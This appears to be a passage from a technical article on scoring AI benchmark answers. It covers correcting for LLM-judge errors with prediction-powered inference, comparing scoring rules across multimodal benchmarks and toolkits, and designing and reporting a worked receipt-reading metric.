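variance = [observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

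Here n is the number of answers that only the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the human-labelled sample. The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's average, and the other two come from estimating its error rates. Evaluators can reduce the total by labelling more answers of whichever kind contributes most. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about 10 correct and 10 wrong answers to find out which kind that is.

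An evaluator who already has human labels could average them and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85, even in the best case, with unlimited answers to grade and a true accuracy of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot responses, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

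The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the labelled sample and the answers being scored. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated judges' error rates on a full test set and applied them to easier parts of it. Thirty of the 35 corrected values were above 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%. More labels would not have helped, because the rates were wrong for those items.

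No correction can recover what a judge misses completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, although people confirmed 23. The correction formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true number.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to report a corrected figure well. A judge classified pairs of comments from different reviewers of the same scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. On a labelled sample, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers then used the bootstrap, redrawing the set of papers and the two error rates at random 10,000 times, and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the corrected results.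 This range includes the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the choice of papers. The researchers acknowledge that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

### Combining many judge scores with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. In its basic form,

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled ones

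Suppose the judge accepts 63% of 1,000 answers from model B. People label another 125 answers and accept 75 (60%), while the judge accepts 80 of the same 125 (64%). The judge's acceptance rate is 4 points too high on the labelled answers, so the estimate is 63 − 4 = 59%. The same formula works for ratings from 1 to 5. It subtracts the judge's average error, so it doesn't need a separate error rate for each rating.

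A poor judge can add more noise than information. A refined version, PPI++, therefore includes a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled ones)

With λ = 1, this is the basic form, and with λ = 0, the estimate is just the human average. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones gets a weight near 0. For model B, the best weight is about 0.73, and the estimate is 60 + 0.73 × (63 − 64), or 59.3%.

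The next table compares the approximate 95% margins for the two invented models, each with 1,000 answers that only the judge grades and 125 that people also label.

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±8.6 points | ±8.6 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±3.8 | ±7.2 |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 | ±5.5 |

An accurate judge makes the estimate from the same number of human labels much more precise, as with model A. The judge is less accurate for model B, and there PPI++ loses less precision than the older correction. But with so few labels, neither method could reliably detect a two-point difference between these models.

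In Fiedler's tests, PPI++ with separate labels for each model was the most dependable method, but it wasn't always accurate. In mathematics, Gemma 3 was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the method put it 0.4 to 0.9 points behind, with intervals that included the true value. In biology, the method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8 points. Fiedler advises researchers to make weaker claims when J is low, rather than look for an estimator that gives a better-looking result.

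Small human samples can also leave rankings uncertain. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference with human labels for 5% of the answers on three text-only benchmarks. On the science benchmark GPQA, the estimated ranking correlated at 0.773 with the true one, with an interval from 0.445 to 0.889. The ranking could therefore be only moderately accurate, although the paper calls its correlations high.

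Judges are least helpful where people's preferences are hard to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in only 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. The researchers trained a classifier to predict, from the prompt and the two responses, when the judge would agree with people. The classifier could help if the judge's errors follow a pattern it can learn.

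Both corrections depend on how the evaluator chooses the answers for people to label. Lee and colleagues show that basic prediction-powered inference is biased if the share of correct answers in the labelled sample differs from that in the benchmark. The older correction still works in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A random sample of each model's own answers to the benchmark meets both conditions, so it is the safest choice.

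Random sampling can waste labels on easy answers, so an evaluator may prefer to use earlier results to choose which answers to label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of prediction-powered inference assume the evaluator doesn't do this, and offers a version for rankings that lets the evaluator choose which pairs of models to compare next. Without such an adjustment, labelling only the answers that look doubtful would make the judge seem worse than it is on the rest of the benchmark.

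## How benchmarks choose a scoring rule and whether their scores compare

Human checks test one scoring rule at a time, and popular benchmarks use very different rules. The table compares ten benchmarks, including *MMMU* (2023) and *MathVista* (2023), a set of mathematical questions about images. Each row gives the rule the benchmark's designers chose, though the evidence in the last column often comes from later researchers.

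| Benchmark | Form of answer | Extraction | Comparison rule | Partial credit | Evidence on agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | word or short phrase | none | votes among ten people's answers | 0.3 per matching person | Mañas and colleagues: rank correlation 0.72 for BLIP-2, 0.85 for a version of BLIP |
| TextVQA | text in a photograph | none | same as VQAv2 | same as VQAv2 | Ye and colleagues: scores about 5 points too low |
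| DocVQA | text in a document | none | ANLS | 0.5 to 1 for near matches | Ye and colleagues: 2–4 points too low |
| ChartQA | word or number | none | numbers within 5%, otherwise exact match | none | Ye and colleagues: 0–3 points too low |
| *MMMU* | option letter or short open answer | regular expressions | same letter, number or phrase | none | none known |
| MMBench | option letter | rules, then GPT-4 | same option in every ordering | none | GPT-4 agreed with volunteers on 91.5% of about 420 hard responses |
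| *MathVista* | option or number | GPT-4 | exact match after clean-up | none | extraction correct on over 99.5% of 200 examples |
| MM-Vet | any length | none | GPT-4 with a reference | steps of 0.1 | Kumar and colleagues: correlation 0.26, for a different judge |
| KMMMU | option, number or text | boxed answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, true or false | none | 88–98% agreement on 600 responses |
| VISTAQA | free text plus a marked region | none | Qwen2.5-14B, right or wrong | only in the combined score | kappa 0.84 on 250 responses |

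A score of 70% means something different in almost every row. On four-option questions, random guessing scores 25% on MMMU but 0.4% on MMBench, which asks each question with the options in four different orders and counts it as correct only if all four answers are right. MM-Vet gives partial credit, so a model could score 70% without giving a single complete answer.

*VISTAQA* has several scores of its own. It asks models to mark the part of the image that supports each answer, and its main score, GROVE, is the average over all questions of

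√(max(answer score, 0.1) × max(region score, 0.1))

A correct answer with a useless region gets 0.32, and a response with both the answer and the region wrong still gets 0.1. A model that got both wrong on every question would therefore score 10%, close to the lowest published result of 11.8%. The choice of score also affects rankings. Of five general-purpose models paired with a program that marks regions, Gemini 3 gave the most correct answers (62.3%) but had the lowest GROVE score (39.6%).

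### When toolkits change the rule

Many researchers run benchmarks through a toolkit instead of the original code. OpenCompass warns that one such toolkit, VLMEvalKit, isn't designed to reproduce the exact figures in benchmark papers. By default, VLMEvalKit gives every model the same prompt. It also always has the model write an answer, whereas SEEDBench compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

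Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer avoids the need for extraction. *Learning to Look* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for yes/no questions. But the method can measure a model's habits, such as favoring one letter, instead of its answers. On the medical benchmark OmniMedVQA, Hasan and Lwowski found that Llama 3.2 gave the letter A the highest probability on 459 of 600 questions, although A was correct on only 29%.

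Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, compared VLMEvalKit with another toolkit, lmms-eval. They used each toolkit's own prompt, which specifies the form of the answer, and a general prompt that only asks for "an appropriate format". These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B:

| Benchmark | lmms-eval, own prompt | lmms-eval, general prompt | VLMEvalKit, own prompt | VLMEvalKit, general prompt |
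|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 88.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 80.5 | 83.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| MMStar (multiple choice) | 62.7 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 61.1 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |

The researchers' examples show that the model wrote different responses to the two prompts on POPE, although they describe the 88-point swing there as a difference in how the toolkits score the same outputs. Their verifier, a small judge that compares answers with references, helps separate wording from substance. On POPE, it scored the lmms-eval responses at 88.4% and 87.1%, so the fall to zero came almost entirely from wording. On OCRBench, it rated all four cases at about 85%, so the gap between the toolkits comes from scoring. On MMStar, its scores were 61.5% and 48.0%, which suggests the general prompt produced fewer correct answers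 in lmms-eval. The verifier is a rough guide, since it matched 85.0% of human verdicts on a test that included many disputed cases, compared with 90.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Implausible scores can indicate a scoring problem. On Lee and colleagues' leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 13.3% on MMBench under exact match, less than a model would get by guessing once per question. The cause is much more likely to be lost or unreadable answers than an inability to interpret the images.

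Two papers can also score a benchmark differently even when both use its official code. MathVista's code can extract answers with a language model or with rules, and *ESC* (2026) uses rules. The choice can matter because the code then assigns the extracted text to the most similar option. Hasan and Lwowski found that this step added about 10 points of spurious credit when they applied it to raw responses, but only 0.9 points after a language model had extracted the answers.

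Small details of a scoring rule can matter even more. The script for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Accepting both forms raised Llama 3.2's score from 44.8% to 74.3% on the same outputs and moved it from fifth to fourth among five models. But Hasan and Lwowski found no reliable change in rankings when they varied only how they handled unreadable responses.

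### Choosing a check for each type of answer

Multiple-choice questions are easier to score than open ones, but their options can help a model find the answer. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), released in November 2025. ReVeL turns multiple-choice questions into open ones and checks each type of answer differently. A rule picks out questions with numerical answers, and a language model sorts the rest into three types. A language model then rewrites every question.

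| Type | How the question changes | Example of a reference answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The question specifies the units and format | 4.87, 30.8 | program compares numbers |
| Keyword | The options disappear, and the reference lists accepted names | BMW, Bayerische Motoren Werke or BMW AG | program compares text |
| Per-option | The model marks every original option true or false | True, False, False, False, False | program compares lists |
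| Open | The options disappear | working as the court painter to the king of Spain | judge |

The per-option type is for questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of these statements is true?" The next table shows how many questions keep their options in this way, how many still need a judge, and how two models' scores change. For EMMA, the table covers only the physics and chemistry questions.

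| Benchmark | Needs a judge | Keeps the options | GPT-5, before → after | InternVL3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 4.1% | 50.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% | 32.2% → 14.5% |
| MMMU | 17.0% | 18.2% | 79.2% → 59.5% | 60.0% → 32.1% |
| MME-RealWorld | 28.4% | 12.6% | 57.8% → 42.4% | 49.6% → 33.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 20.8% | 19.9% | 84.6% → 67.6% | 55.3% → 39.0% |

The low need for a judge on EMMA is therefore less impressive than it looks, since half of its questions became true/false lists.

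Liu and colleagues compared ReVeL's checks with a language-model judge on 600 responses. ReVeL's verdicts were correct for 98.5% and the judge's for 97.3%, a difference of about seven responses. ReVeL wrongly accepted 0.3% of incorrect answers, compared with 2.0% for the judge. On MMMU, however, the judge was more accurate (97.3% compared with 96.0%) because ReVeL rejected 6.8% of correct answers. Ranges are a common cause of such errors, since a model can write "1.30 to 40.45" in many ways and no list of accepted strings covers them all. These results support using programs to score most answers, mainly because programs are cheaper and more predictable, since the gain in accuracy is too small to decide the choice.

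### Why scores fall without options

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in scores to "inflation" in the multiple-choice results. This is only partly right, because removing the answer options not only prevents lucky guesses but also changes the task and makes the scoring stricter. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much each effect contributed to GPT-5's drop of about 20 points on MMMU.

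In the human check, ReVeL accepted 93.2% of correct MMMU answers and 1.3% of wrong ones. If these rates hold for GPT-5, the usual correction for scoring errors raises its score from 59.5% to (0.595 + 0.987 − 1)/(0.932 + 0.987 − 1), or about 63%. Strict scoring would then explain about 4 points of the fall in its score.

**Lost guessing.** A model that knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly among k options on the rest scores

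p + (1 − p)/k

With p = 0.63 and four options, this is about 72.5%. Blind guessing would therefore explain about 9 points, leaving about 7 of the 20 unexplained.

**Help from the options.** The rest of the gap must come mainly from information in the options and from changes to the task. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, blind guessing would add only about 3 points to GPT-5's open score, and the human check found no errors in ReVeL's verdicts. That leaves about 14 of the 17 points unexplained by either. The reverse experiment supports this explanation. When Liu and colleagues added six options to two sets of questions originally written as open-ended, scores rose by more than blind guessing could explain.

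Some of this help is fair, because options can show what kind of answer is expected. When Liu and colleagues deleted the options from MMMU questions, only 44.1% of the questions were still clear and had a single answer. Rewriting a question can also add a hint. For example, a question about what Goya was doing when he created a painting became one about his "professional position", which rules out the original option of political exile.

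The true/false format creates a different difficulty. If its errors are independent, a model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time. In 72% of GPT-5's wrong answers to true/false versions of MMMU-Pro questions, it marked more than one statement true. In the original format, it would have had to choose between them and might have chosen correctly.

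The drop in scores from multiple-choice to open questions therefore shows that the two formats measure different abilities, but not how much of a multiple-choice score is undeserved. Open questions are the better test for a product whose users won't supply answer options.

### A metric for shop receipts

The same approach works for tests that mix several types of answer. Suppose a developer is testing how well models read photographs of receipts. One receipt, from Greenfield Market in London, is dated 03/04/2026 and lists milk (£1.20), two loaves of bread (£1.80 each) and eggs (£2.60). These add up to £7.40, but the printed total is £8.40. The customer paid £10 in cash.

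The model is prompted to reason first, if it needs to, and then end with a line beginning "Answer:". A script extracts that line without access to the reference answer, and a response without the line counts as wrong.

| Question | Reference | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the printed total, in pounds? | 8.40 | same amount, to the penny | 0 or 1 |
| What is the date, as year-month-day? | 2026-04-03 | same calendar day | 0 or 1 |
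| What is the shop called? | Greenfield Market, Greenfield | exact match with any accepted name, then a judge for the rest | 0 or 1 |
| Which items did the customer buy? List repeated items separately. | milk, bread, bread, eggs | pair items one to one, then compute F1 | 0 to 1 |
| Is anything unusual here? | The total is £1 too high | judge with a checklist | 0 or 1 |

The total needs an exact rule because it is printed on the receipt as £8.40. A 5% margin would accept anything from £7.98 to £8.82, and ANLS would give "7.40" a score of 0.75. The wording "printed total" also matters because a model that added up the prices could reasonably answer £7.40.

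For lists, *MMRC* (2025) uses precision. If the correct list is "milk, bread, bread, eggs", a model that lists only "milk" gets full marks. The formula also treats each answer as a set, so it can't detect that a model missed the second "bread". Pairing items one to one and computing F1 solves both problems. The answer "milk, bread, eggs" then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/4, so its F1 is 0.86.

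A program should do the pairing, using a list of accepted names for abbreviations on the receipt. Judges can be too lenient with lists. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026) collected 3,908 answers that a judge accepted and a rule rejected. In 51.7% of them, the model's set of items had no clear connection to the reference.

The last question has no fixed form of answer, so it needs a judge. The judge receives a full transcription of the receipt and two requirements: the answer must identify every listed problem and must not allege a false one. An answer must meet both to score 1. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) uses the same all-or-nothing rule and also reports the share of criteria met, which distinguishes near misses from complete failures. Its three judges agreed on over 90% of individual criteria. If a model reports a real problem that the annotators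 missed, a person should correct the reference and rescore every model.

Half of the receipts should have no faults, because models often answer as if there is something to find when the question implies there is. About 27% of *VISTAQA*'s questions are unanswerable or ask about something absent from the image. GPT-5.4 answered 25.2% of these correctly, compared with 64.1% of the others. The developer should therefore report results for normal and faulty receipts separately.

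Before scoring any model, the developer can test the rules on invented responses like these:

| Question | Response | Correct score | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | £8.4 | 1 | currency sign and missing zero |
| Total | 8.40 or 10.00 | 0 | several candidates |
| Date | 3 April 2026 | 1 | a different format |
| Date | 2026-03-04 | 0 | day and month swapped |
| Shop | Greenfield Pharmacy | 0 | a partly matching name |
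| Items | eggs, bread, milk, bread | 1 | a different order |
| Items | milk, bread, bread, eggs, butter | 0.89 | an invented item |
| Unusual | The total is £1 more than the prices add up to. | 1 | the reference in other words |
| Unusual | The total is £1 too high and the milk appears twice. | 0 | a true problem plus a false one |

People then need to check real responses from every model. A reasonable sample is 50 random responses for each of the first four questions and 200 for the last, half of them about normal receipts. If people find no scoring errors among 50 responses, the true error rate could still be about 6%. If the judge's scores match theirs on 90% of the 200, the margin of error is about ±4 points.

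Two people should mark each response, seeing the receipt but not the scorer's verdict. They first write down the answer the model gave, then decide whether it is right. The reviewers for Lee and colleagues' KMMMU also made these decisions separately, which shows whether an error came from the extractor or the model. The sample must not include responses the developer used to improve the judge's prompt.

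Five separate scores are more informative than one, because a model that reads totals well may still be poor at spotting problems. If the developer needs a single figure, they can average the five. *ASTERISM* averages the scores for its seven task categories this way, so that the largest categories don't dominate the result.

### What a report must state

Another team can reproduce a score only if it knows every choice that affected it. For the receipt test, a complete statement might look like this:

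| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | exact identifier, date of access, temperature and length limit |
| Data | benchmark version, number of questions and image resolution |
| Prompt | full text, including the "Answer:" instruction |
| Extractor | code version; takes the last "Answer:" line |
| Comparison | code version, accepted names and averaging method |
| Judge | exact version, full prompt, settings and number of runs |
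| Unparsed share | 1.2% for model A and 6.5% for model B, all counted as wrong |
| Raw outputs | every response, extracted answer and verdict |

The name of a metric isn't enough to show that two scores are comparable, since versions of ANLS use different cut-offs. Lee and colleagues built a system that saves the settings, responses and processed answers from every run. After each software update, they score a few fixed models again to detect unintended changes.

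The judge needs to be described in the same detail. Among the judges compared in *CLBench-V* (2026), a small version of Qwen3-VL gave the highest average score and a much larger version gave the lowest. Scores can still vary when the version is fixed, and *MM-Vet v2* found some variation even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of responses that couldn't be parsed, along with scores under at least two rules. But a share of zero doesn't guarantee a sound score. On MMAD, a benchmark of industrial defects, their scripts found an answer in every response from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The model scored 78.4% when the script kept the last matching letter and 68.9% when it kept the first. MMAD's code includes both versions.

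Raw outputs are the most useful item on the list, because they let other researchers find such errors and apply a different scoring rule without running the model again. They are also the only way to rescore a model after its developer withdraws it.
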